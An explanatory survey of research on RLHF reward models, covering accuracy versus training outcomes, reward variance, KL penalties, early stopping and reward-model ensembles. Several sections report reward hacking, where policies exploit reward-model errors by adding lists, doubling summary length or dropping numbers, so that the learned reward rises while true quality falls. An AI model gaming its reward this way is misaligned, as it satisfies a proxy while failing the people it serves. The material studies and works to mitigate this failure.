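Testing reward models on the starting policy's own answers did not reliably make their accuracy a better predictor of training results. The quality of the answers mattered more. The most informative test pairs for PPO were a very good answer and a middling one, while those for best-of-N were a middling answer and a poor one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further towards the best answers, so the reward model's mistakes on those answers do more harm.

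The choice of prompts mattered too. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results. Comparing five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation for PPO from 0.64 to as much as 0.69. When the labelling budget was fixed, though, the extra answers had no significant advantage for PPO.

A short calculation shows why accuracy might have been enough, and why it isn't. Suppose the learned reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. The accuracy a then determines what share of any gain in the learned reward is real:

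$$\text{real share} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi\,(a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

At 60% accuracy about a tenth of the gain is real, at 75% half, and at 90% about nine-tenths. Gao and colleagues point out that under these assumptions the true reward would never fall, because a fixed share of every gain is real. In actual training it does fall, so some errors must be of another kind, such as high scores for rare but bad answers. Accuracy doesn't distinguish between these kinds of error, and Wen and colleagues found that true reward held steady in training with one reward model but dropped with another of similar accuracy.

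### Human votes after training

Both of those studies used another reward model in place of human judgement, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) used human votes. The researchers trained a copy of the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of nine popular reward models. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and collected 12,190 votes.

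The reward models' accuracy on an earlier set of 16,038 human preferences predicted these votes best, with a Pearson correlation of 0.77. Scoring each reward model by its weakest category of prompt, such as coding or mathematics, raised the correlation to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that a language model can exploit a reward model's weakness in any one area during training.

One plausible alternative was to have each reward model rank 20 well-known language models and compare that ranking with the human one. Agreement between the two rankings had almost no correlation with the results of training, perhaps because averaging over many answers hides mistakes on individual ones. Another alternative, the score on RewardBench, correlated negatively with the votes.

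The strongest language model scored 1216 on the Arena scale and the weakest 1172, which means the strongest would win about 56% of votes between the two. The untrained model scored 1178, so four of the nine reward models, including the largest at 340 billion parameters, produced no improvement that voters could detect.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.2 to 0.95. The 0.77 also comes from the best of many measures that Frick and colleagues tried, and picking the best tends to inflate the correlation. The two most successful reward models came from the Athene series, which several members of the team had helped build.

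The training method also matters. Frick and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a model more likely to give the preferred answer in each of a fixed set of pairs. The reward model selected those pairs from 16 answers per prompt, all generated by the starting policy. It never scored answers from the policy during training, so it could not reward mistakes that emerged then. This use of the reward model is closer to best-of-N selection than to reinforcement learning, and Frick and colleagues caution that PPO may require something different.

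### The same reward models in selection and in PPO

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested both uses in *RewardBench 2*. Their benchmark contains 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model must score the one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

For the selection test, the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT generated 16 answers to each question in seven standard test sets, and each of 113 reward models selected the answer it scored highest. The reward models' benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the average quality of the selected answers.

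For the training test, Malik and colleagues ran PPO on the same language model with 17 of the reward models. Before training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine test sets. The selection and training columns below use different test sets, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Reward models | Number | Benchmark score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
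| Matched to the policy | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Matched, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Built from a different model family | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Trained on different prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

Among the nine matched models, a better benchmark score did not lead to a better policy. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.5. The three reward models with the highest benchmark scores were also the best at selection, yet PPO training with them barely improved the policy. These three reward models were built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but had different later training.

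Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark score correlates at 0.72 with the PPO results and 0.91 with the selection results. Without the worst reward model, the correlation with selection is still 0.87, but the correlation with PPO drops to 0.21. An engineer could use the benchmark to reject a broken reward model, as with the offline robot tests, but not to choose among reasonable ones.

The similar results among the matched models may make PPO look safer than it is. Malik and colleagues reported the checkpoint with the best actual test results from several training settings. If a policy improved and later declined, the table shows only the improvement. A developer without a trustworthy measure of quality would find it harder to stop training at the right moment.

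They recommend applying the data and method behind a high-scoring reward model to one's own language model, instead of downloading the reward model.

### Why selection is easier to predict

Best-of-N can only return an answer that the original model wrote. Selection makes no answer more than N times as likely as before, so by the earlier bound on policy error, it can raise the reward model's average error at most N-fold. This limit is fairly tight when N is 16, and PPO has no such limit.

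PPO also builds on its own results, so a behavior that receives undeserved reward on one prompt can grow stronger and spread to others. In selection, a mistake on one prompt does not affect the others. This may be why Wen and colleagues found that, for mathematics, reward-model accuracy predicted PPO results so poorly.

Selection depends only on which answer scores highest, but the speed of reinforcement learning also depends on the reward variance, which measures how widely the scores are spread over the policy's likely answers.

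*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) reports that three reward models performed similarly in best-of-N sampling, but two of them soon led to reward hacking and falling quality under PPO. Best-of-N performance therefore did not predict which model was safer to train on.

Results from PPO and best-of-N differ partly because PPO moves further from the initial policy. Gao and colleagues found that PPO used far more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so equal divergence does not mean equal optimisation. When they compared the methods at equal learned reward, the true rewards were much more alike, and PPO's true reward eventually reached a higher peak.

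Distance may also explain the failure of the reward models from a different family. These models were the best at choosing among 16 of the starting policy's answers, so the trouble must have arisen during training, though Malik and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text written by the model they were built from. This bias might matter little when choosing among 16 answers from one source, but PPO could keep moving the policy towards the higher-scoring text.

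### Has the link become stronger?

Ordinary accuracy also predicted training results poorly in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO, to train four small language models with each of 13 reward models, repeating every run three times. The Spearman correlation between accuracy and the gain in true reward was below 0.4 for every language model and negative in some settings.

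The conditions should have helped accuracy predict the training results, because the same ground-truth model judged both the test pairs and the trained policies, and the test pairs used the training prompts. Wen and colleagues had found 0.61 with PPO, but their ten reward models were variations on one design. Shang and colleagues compared separately developed reward models, which is closer to the choice a developer faces.

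Shang and colleagues argue that accuracy counts all ranking errors as equally harmful, although some do no harm. As in the drawer task, training tends to reduce behaviour that scores below the policy's average, so wrongly ranking a bad answer above a good one often does little harm if the bad answer still scores below average. They therefore proposed harm-aware accuracy, which ignores an error if every worse answer scores below that average.

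An error in the reward model can even speed up learning. In one simulation, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all the others −1. If the policy starts out much more likely to give the mediocre answer, training on the true reward first makes that answer dominant and then stalls. With a less accurate reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy moves straight to the best one.

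Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the training results better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with them also stayed below 0.4. It has to be recalculated for each policy because the average score depends on that policy's answers.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. It reports that its scores correlate significantly better with both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

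In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before choosing an answer. Two of them, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, differed in accuracy by at most 0.6 points on each of three benchmarks. Yet a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose.

The reward models differed more in their reasons than in their choices. On one benchmark, RRM-32B gave unsound reasons for 59% of its correct choices, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. In one example of an unsound reason, a user describes a presentation that went badly, and a reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because that reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on that judgement could learn to add bullet points instead of sympathy.

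Lai and colleagues counted a reward model's choice as correct only if its reasons were also sound. This stricter score had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96 with the results of training, depending on the benchmark, compared with 0.22 to 0.38 for ordinary accuracy.

The contrast depends heavily on RRM-32B, one of seven reward models in the comparison. For the other six, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for ordinary accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score, which checks the reasons. The stricter score is still the better predictor, and it identified a bad reward model that accuracy had missed. But those six are all versions of Qwen3, and Gemini 3 Pro both supplied the reference reasons and judged whether the reward models' reasons matched them.

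## Why can an accurate reward model lead to slow learning?

Accuracy depends only on which of two answers scores higher, but a policy learns from how much higher it scores. Razin and colleagues measure this second property by the reward variance. For one prompt, if π(y) is the probability that the policy gives answer y and V is the policy's average score, it is

$$\text{Var} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)^2 = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(y)-r(y'))^2\big]$$

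where y and y′ in the last expression are two independent answers from the policy. Reward variance is therefore half the average squared gap between two answers the policy might give. Answers it almost never gives hardly count.

### Same ranking, different gaps

Suppose a policy gives a good answer 30% of the time, a mediocre one 69.9% and a bad one 0.1%. Two reward models both rank the three answers correctly and use the full range from −1 to 1. They differ only in the reward they give the mediocre answer.

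The simplest kind of policy stores one adjustable number per answer and converts these numbers into probabilities with the softmax function. Training moves each number in proportion to the gradient of the expected reward, which for answer y is π(y)(r(y) − V), where π(y) is the probability of y, r(y) is its reward, and V is the policy's average reward.

| Answer | Probability | Wide-gap score | Gradient | Narrow-gap score | Gradient |
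|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 30% | 1 | +0.210 | 1 | +0.0048 |
| Mediocre | 69.9% | 0 | −0.209 | 0.98 | −0.0028 |
| Bad | 0.1% | −1 | −0.001 | −1 | −0.0020 |

The reward variance is 0.21 for the wide-gap model and 0.004 for the narrow-gap model. The narrow-gap model also pushes the policy towards the good answer 44 times more weakly. It separates good answers from bad ones very clearly, but this policy already avoids the bad one.

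The absolute values of the three gradient entries add up to the average distance between a score and V. This average can't exceed the standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance. So if the likely answers all get nearly the same score, the gradient is small, however well the reward model ranks them.

A language model uses the same weights for every prompt and every word, which makes the proof harder. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (Razin, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) shows that the gradient for one prompt is at most a constant times the 2/3 power of the standard deviation of its responses' rewards. If the standard deviation falls to an eighth, this limit falls to a quarter. A similar limit applies to PPO. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't solve the problem because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch, so a prompt with nearly equal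 rewards still contributes little compared with the others.

In three of seven text datasets, the model's outputs for many prompts all received nearly the same reward, even though the average reward left plenty of room for improvement. Reinforcement learning improved the reward on these prompts very little. Raising the learning rate or making the outputs more random was not enough to fix this, but starting with a short phase of supervised training on good answers helped. On some datasets, supervised training on 1% of the prompts was enough for reinforcement learning to reach 96% of the reward it achieved after supervised training on all of them.

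### How slow does learning have to be?

A small gradient at the start doesn't prove that learning will stay slow, because the gradient could grow quickly. The 2025 paper by Razin and colleagues rules this out by showing that low variance also makes the higher derivatives small. The time t needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount satisfies

$$t \;\ge\; c\,\Big(\text{average over prompts of } \text{Var}\Big)^{-1/3}$$

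The variance is the learned reward's variance under the starting policy. The limit applies to gains in the learned reward, the ground-truth reward or any other reward between −1 and 1. The constant c depends on the size of the gain, the weight of the KL penalty, the maximum answer length and how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights.

The theorem assumes that the policy picks each word with a softmax, as ordinary language models do. It also assumes that training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers. In principle, a network could avoid the slowdown if its outputs became much more sensitive to its weights during training.

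This limit is fairly mild, since cutting the variance to a thousandth raises the minimum learning time only tenfold. The limit is also just a lower bound on that time, so high variance does not guarantee fast learning.

A perfectly accurate reward model can make learning arbitrarily slow, and a very inaccurate one can make it fast. Razin and colleagues proved that for any starting policy that stores a separate number for each answer, there is a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly yet makes learning fast. It gives one good answer a high score and scores all the others near zero, in the reverse of their correct order. With 1,000 possible answers, it ranks at most 0.2% of the pairs correctly. Training still succeeds because the policy only needs one good answer to move towards, although it takes longer if the policy rarely gives that answer at the start.

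Best-of-N selection has no such problem, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it.

### Six reward models and one policy

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with RLOO. ArmoRM, a separate reward model, supplied the ground-truth reward. They also trained five reward models on pairs of answers that ArmoRM had labelled. Each reward model had a different share of prompts with on-policy answers, meaning answers written by the starting policy. The other answers came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset.

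The sixth reward model is ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts. This preserves every ranking but removes nearly all the score variance on those prompts.

The models were first rescaled so that each one's scores for 5,000 answers to 500 prompts had a standard deviation of 1. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total variance that is between answers to the same prompt. The rest is between prompts, which doesn't help the policy choose an answer. The last column follows from the rank correlations in the paper.

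| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Place by true gain after one epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% | 3rd |
| 75% on-policy | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% | 2nd |
| 50% on-policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% | 1st |
| 25% on-policy | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% | 4th |
| 0% on-policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% | 6th |
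| Accurate, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% | 5th |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% | – |

After one epoch (here, half a pass through the prompts), reward variance had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with the gain in ground-truth reward, while on-policy accuracy had a correlation of −0.28. The highest correlation, 0.94, came from averaging reward variance with accuracy, using the mean of accuracy on on-policy and off-policy answers.

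The negative correlation between accuracy and true gain depends on the artificial model. Among the five trained models, on-policy accuracy and variance have a correlation of 0.999 and rank the models identically. Each has a rank correlation of 0.6 with the true gain, so it is impossible to tell from these five models which property mattered. The artificial model separates the two because it has the highest accuracy and the lowest variance. Its result proves that high accuracy isn't sufficient, but a developer choosing among ordinary reward models should not expect the more accurate ones to do worse.

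Variance isn't sufficient either. The artificial model finished ahead of the model trained without on-policy answers, even though the latter had almost three times the variance. The correlation of 0.83 is based on only six reward models, so its 95% interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.98, and the correlation was much weaker in the other experiments.

| Experiment | Variance and gain in learned reward | Variance and gain in true reward | Variance plus accuracy and gain in true reward |
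|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, different rescaling | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different ground truth | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Variance predicts how fast the learned reward will rise much better than it predicts the gain in true reward. In the last experiment, the five trained models had similar variances, between 0.69 and 0.76, so variance could explain little of the difference in their results.

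Other researchers have found the same link between reward variance and improvement where the reward was correct or known. *p1* (2026) trained a model to write better system prompts, using one competition mathematics problem at a time. Across ten problems, the gain in reward rose roughly linearly with the reward variance among the candidate prompts. In controlled tests, *Learning from Failures* (2026) found that the improvement over supervised fine-tuning also grew with reward variance.

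### Wrong rewards and uninformative rewards

A reward is wrong if it favours the wrong behaviour, and uninformative if it hardly distinguishes between the behaviours the policy is likely to produce. More training helps when the reward is uninformative, provided its small differences are correct, but does more damage when the reward is wrong. Razin and colleagues saw this trade-off when they trained policies for six epochs. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward raised the ground-truth reward faster than training on the ground truth, ArmoRM, which had a lower variance than all five learned models. With longer training, the ground-truth reward levelled off sooner under the learned models, and it could fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given ground-truth reward with less KL divergence from the starting policy.

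An inaccurate reward model with high reward variance can train a policy better than an accurate one with low variance over a short run, but worse over a long run. A developer who reports results after only one epoch may miss this reversal.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than one raises the variance without adding any information. It also enlarges both the reward model's errors and the noise in the gradient, which training estimates from a few answers per prompt (two in these experiments). In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that this scaling did not change their results.

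Rescaling can even turn an uninformative reward into a wrong one. *Power Reinforcement Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models with Super-Linear Advantage Shaping* (2026) describes this problem in image generation, where popular reward models give nearly identical scores to different images made from the same prompt. Some training algorithms divide each score's distance from the average by the spread of scores for that prompt. When the spread is tiny, this division magnifies meaningless differences. Training the image generator on those differences then makes its images worse even as their scores improve.

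### Different policies need different reward models

Reward variance depends on which answers the policy is likely to give, so no reward model is informative for every policy. The narrow-gap model from the earlier example has a variance of 0.004 because the policy almost never gives the bad answer. For a policy that gives the bad answer 60% of the time, the good one 30% and the mediocre one 10%, the same scores have a variance of 0.96.

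Razin and colleagues proved that which of two reward models trains a policy better can depend on the policy. For example, suppose answers A and B are equally good. One reward model gives A a score of 1 and every other answer −1, and the other does the same for B. A policy that often gives A but almost never B learns quickly from the first model. It learns very slowly from the second because nearly all its answers score −1. The reverse is true for a policy that often gives B but almost never A.

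They also trained several language models with four publicly available reward models. The table shows the gain in ground-truth reward for the three smaller policies, averaged over three runs, with each policy's best result in bold.

| Starting policy | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.173 | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | **0.320** | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.274 |
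| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.097 | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.101 |

RM-Tulu-V2-8B ranked first among the reward models with one Llama policy and last with the other. This is the clearest reversal, since some of the other gaps are within the variation between runs. The evidence from larger policies is weaker because GRM-Llama-3.2-3B gave the highest average gain for all three policies with about 3 billion parameters.

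Choosing the reward model with the highest variance also would not have produced the largest true gain for any policy. That model was always RM-Gemma-2B, which usually produced the largest increase in its own score but was the least accurate on the policies' answers. For Pythia-1B, the largest true gain came from GRM-Gemma-2-2B, which had the lowest variance. Low variance seems to be a reason to reject a reward model, but above some level of variance, accuracy matters more.

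Measuring reward variance only before training can also miss a later slowdown, such as the stall on a mediocre answer in the simulation by Shang and colleagues. With the same rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, suppose a policy starts by giving the best answer 1% of the time, the mediocre one 92% and a bad one 7%. The initial reward variance is 0.21. Wrongly scoring the mediocre answer −1, the error that sped up learning, lowers this initial variance to 0.04. Under the true reward, the policy first stops giving bad answers. If it then gives the mediocre answer 99% of the time and the best one 1%, the variance falls to 0.0004.

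### When a correct success signal teaches almost nothing

In robot control, the most familiar uninformative reward is a success signal that is always correct. If a policy succeeds with probability p, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.16 at a success rate of 20% but only 0.001 at 0.1%.

Many algorithms compare a small group of attempts at the same task. With eight attempts, a policy that succeeds 20% of the time produces both successes and failures in 83% of groups. At a success rate of 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups contain both, and the rest contribute nothing to the update.

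*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four training methods on a task that the starting language model never solved. None of them received any reward or learned the task. Two estimate the value of intermediate steps by continuing from them many times, but this did not help because those continuations failed too. When the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time, all four methods solved the task.

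The same pattern appears when video models learn to solve puzzles. According to *Video Models Can Reason with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a success signal was enough for mazes, which the model already solved fairly often before this training. The signal provided little useful information for the harder puzzles FlowFree and Sokoban, which the model almost never solved at first. On those puzzles, the model could learn from partial credit for getting some of the structure right.

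*Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) reports that PPO often failed to learn within a practical amount of training when the rewards were simple and sparse. With the same rewards, learning was much more successful when a pretrained robot policy guided the agent early in training.

Besides having low variance, a sparse reward makes credit assignment difficult. *DenseReward* (2026) emphasises this second problem: a single score at the end of an attempt doesn't show which of the robot's many movements caused the result. A dense reward, which scores every step, can help with both problems.

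*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* builds a dense reward from success labels alone by training a model to estimate the probability of eventual success from everything that has happened so far in the attempt. If the estimate rises from 30% before a grasp to 70% after it, the grasp gets credit immediately. But the model learns these probabilities from recorded outcomes, so it needs some successes among them. If every recorded attempt failed, the best estimate would be zero at every step.

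A success signal also loses its variance when a policy becomes very good. *Z-1* (2026) deals with this by multiplying the reward for success by γ^d, where d is the time taken and γ is slightly below 1. When every attempt in a group succeeds, each attempt's credit is its reward minus the slowest attempt's reward. With γ = 0.99, successes after 10, 12 and 20 units of time earn rewards of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.82, so their credits are about 0.09, 0.07 and 0. This assumes that faster is better, which may not hold for a robot handling something fragile.

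Successful attempts can differ in several ways, including speed. *Where Success Breaks* (2026) argues that training with a success signal is unreliable because the signal treats barely successful and efficient attempts alike. The robot policy π₀.₅ learned faster and reached higher final success on every task when the reward also reflected progress.

Partial credit can also trap a policy, for the same reason that a mediocre answer can. Shang and colleagues trained a language model to follow two instructions at once, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only if the model followed both. When one instruction was much easier for the starting model, the model sometimes learned only that one with partial credit but learned both with the stricter reward. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work.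 In some other cases, partial credit succeeded where the stricter reward failed, so how often the starting model follows each instruction helps predict which reward will work but does not determine it.

### Training reward models to spread their scores

Razin and colleagues left open how to train a reward model with higher variance, though they suggested encouraging larger gaps between the better and worse answers. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, try a related idea. Their model learns from comparisons how unsafe a robot's behaviour is, and outputs a cost instead of a reward. To the usual training loss they add

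$$L_{\text{SNR}} = -\zeta\,\frac{\text{Var}(\hat C)}{H}$$

where Ĉ is the predicted cost of an attempt, H is the entropy of the preference labels, a measure of how uncertain they are, and ζ sets the strength of the term. Training makes the loss as small as possible, so it favours costs that are more spread out, especially when the labels are clear.

The full method was safer and earned more reward than the alternatives. However, it also changes how the model learns from unsafe attempts, so this comparison does not isolate the benefit of higher variance. In addition, the first stage of training measures variance over attempts collected in advance. According to the theory, the variance that matters is over attempts the current policy is likely to make, and the two can differ considerably.

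*Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) adds reward variance while limiting the risk of rewarding wrong answers. An automatic checker sorts a language model's answers to mathematics problems into correct and incorrect. A reward model then gives finer scores within each group, and the method restricts their range to preserve the checker's distinction between the groups. It also gives more weight to difficult prompts, where the finer scores are most useful. On several mathematics benchmarks, the combination did better than the checker or the reward model alone.

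## What limits the damage from a flawed reward during training?

Every learned reward has errors, so engineers also try to limit the harm those errors do while the policy trains. They can keep the policy close to its starting point, lower the scores of behaviour the reward model may be misjudging, retrain the reward model as the policy changes, or track outcomes with a separate measure.

### Staying close to the starting policy

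Besides adding a KL penalty, an engineer can use early stopping, which ends training before the policy has moved far. Both methods rely on the reward model being most accurate on familiar behaviour, and neither changes which behaviour it scores highly. Under the best policy for a KL penalty of weight β, an attempt that the reward model overscores by 1 becomes e^(1/β) times more common relative to correctly scored attempts. That factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and 55 at β = 0.25, and it stays above 1 however large β is. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that the amount of true reward lost to the errors depends on the same exponential factor.

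Luo and colleagues measured this on their second drawer layout. The table compares policies trained on Robometer's score alone with policies trained on that score multiplied by the output of a success classifier trained on labelled attempts. Changes are in percentage points.

| Training completed | KL, Robometer | Success | Wrong-object failures | KL, Robometer × classifier | Success | Wrong-object failures |
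|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.46 | +1.1 | +0.7 | 0.55 | +3.2 | −0.4 |
| 50% | 1.01 | +3.1 | +2.0 | 1.20 | +8.6 | −0.7 |
| 75% | 1.62 | +6.2 | +2.7 | 1.80 | +12.6 | −1.5 |
| 100% | 2.15 | +8.4 | +3.8 | 2.38 | +15.5 | −0.6 |

Stopping after a quarter of the training would have avoided most of the extra wrong-object failures, but it would also have lost nearly all of the gain in success. The policies trained with the classifier moved slightly further from the starting policy but did not have more wrong-object failures. A KL penalty of weight 0.04 also did not prevent the worst case, in which a selector's successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64.

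*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so. Suppose the starting policy's attempts score above x with probability 1/x², and the very high scores are all errors. A new policy could draw 1% of its attempts from those scoring above 10,000 and leave the rest unchanged. Its average score would rise by about 200, with a KL divergence of only 0.13 from the starting policy. If the scores were normally distributed, the same divergence could raise the average by at most half a standard deviation. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared to have light tails.

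Early stopping also depends on choosing the right step to stop at. *Critical-State RL* (2026) illustrates this with a policy that has one parameter, θ. The learned reward is 1 − e^(−θ), which keeps rising, and the true reward is the learned reward minus cθ. With c = 0.15, the true reward peaks at 0.565 on step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60. Over 400 noisy runs, stopping when the true reward no longer improved ended training after 9 steps on average, with a true reward of 0.560. Applying the same rule to the learned reward ended training after 19 steps, with a true reward of 0.547.

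The learned reward worked nearly as well here because the error was small. Raising c to 0.45 moves the true peak to step 2 but doesn't affect the learned reward, so the second rule would still stop at about step 19. By then the true reward would be about −0.2, below its starting value of 0.

KL penalties also slow learning, and some developers now omit them when a fixed rule checks the answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the penalty a "last-resort hedge" and argues for correcting the reward instead.

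In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) try to steer the policy towards behaviour that the reward model scores accurately. They argue that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks in the reward, where a small change, such as different formatting, greatly raises the score. Their method penalises large policy gradients, which favours flatter regions. In one run, a small language model was trained on mathematics with another model judging its answers, and the gradient grew as true performance collapsed. The penalty prevented the collapse. It also outperformed a KL penalty across their experiments, but they do not show that it keeps a policy out of flat regions where the reward is wrong. A reward model that consistently confuses two drawers could create such a region.

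### Lowering uncertain scores

An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same behaviour. If they disagree, at least one must be wrong, so an engineer can lower the score. Two common rules take the lowest of the k scores, or subtract a multiple λ of their variance from their mean R̄:

$$R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i R_i \qquad\qquad R_{\text{var}} = \bar R - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(R_i-\bar R)^2$$

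In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested both rules on a language model. They trained five reward models on the same comparisons, a quarter of which were deliberately mislabelled, and the models differed only in random seed. A much larger reward model supplied the true reward. Without a KL penalty, the two rules reduced the eventual fall in true reward but did not eliminate it. With a penalty of weight 0.01, they prevented the fall without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent it, which substantially reduced performance. The ensemble and the single model used the same number of labels and PPO steps, but the ensemble needed more computing because all five models had to score every answer.

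Giving one reward model several output heads takes less compute than using several separate models. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), a model with three heads performed about as well as three separate models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies the same caution to best-of-N selection by subtracting a weighted estimate of the reward model's uncertainty about each answer from that answer's score.

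### Two ensembles and the wrong drawer

In the earlier example, the robot has to open the middle drawer. Suppose that all five reward models in an ensemble give that outcome 1. Opening the upper drawer should get 0, but the models give it 2.0, 1.8, 1.6, 0.3 and 0.3. A second ensemble gives the upper-drawer outcome 1.25, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2 and 1.15. Every model gives the remaining outcomes 0. The table uses the same starting policy and update rule as before.

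| Combined score | Upper drawer, first ensemble | Success after 10 updates | Upper drawer, second ensemble | Success after 10 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.20 | 12% | 1.20 | 12% |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 0.92 | 69% | 1.20 | 12% |
| Mean minus variance | 0.64 | 97% | 1.20 | 12% |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 99.9% | 1.15 | 18% |

Both ensembles have the same mean, but the models' outputs differ only in the first. Even there, the robot opens the upper drawer in 31% of attempts under the milder variance penalty, up from 20% at the start. Neither rule helps in the second ensemble, because variance measures how far the models are from each other, and these models are all wrong by about the same amount.

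Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the rules in the table from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big)$$

This approaches the mean as β grows large and the minimum as β shrinks toward zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Hahami and colleagues suggest using the KL weight as β, so that the engineer does not have to tune λ separately.

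The normal approximation can be far too pessimistic, though. Ten updates in the drawer example correspond to β = 0.1. For the first ensemble, the full formula then gives the upper drawer 0.39, while the approximation gives −1.6, well below all five scores. With only five models, the variance estimate is also typically off by about 71%.

### Why reward models share errors

Reward models trained on the same comparisons tend to learn the same accidental patterns. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) studied how much variety among reward models helps. For each task and model size, they fine-tuned five separately pretrained language models five times each, producing 25 reward models. These had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons but often disagreed about the answers of a policy trained on one of them. Models with different pretraining disagreed more.

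Ensembles of separately pretrained reward models also worked better than ensembles with shared pretraining. At the largest reward model size, a summary chosen by a single reward model beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 90% for one with separate pretraining.

But five kinds of reward hacking persisted with every ensemble. For example, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the assistant training data contained lists. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries doubled in length when the reward models scored overall quality, and lost their numbers when the reward models scored factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that an ensemble can represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, yet its models can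 all make the same mistake far from the training data.

Adding reward models to an ensemble does not remove an error they all share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that as an ensemble grows, the true reward of a policy trained on it approaches that of a policy trained on the average of all such reward models. Any bias in that average therefore remains. Using several evaluators also failed to prevent reward hacking in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026). The language model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first but later fell while the combined reward kept rising.

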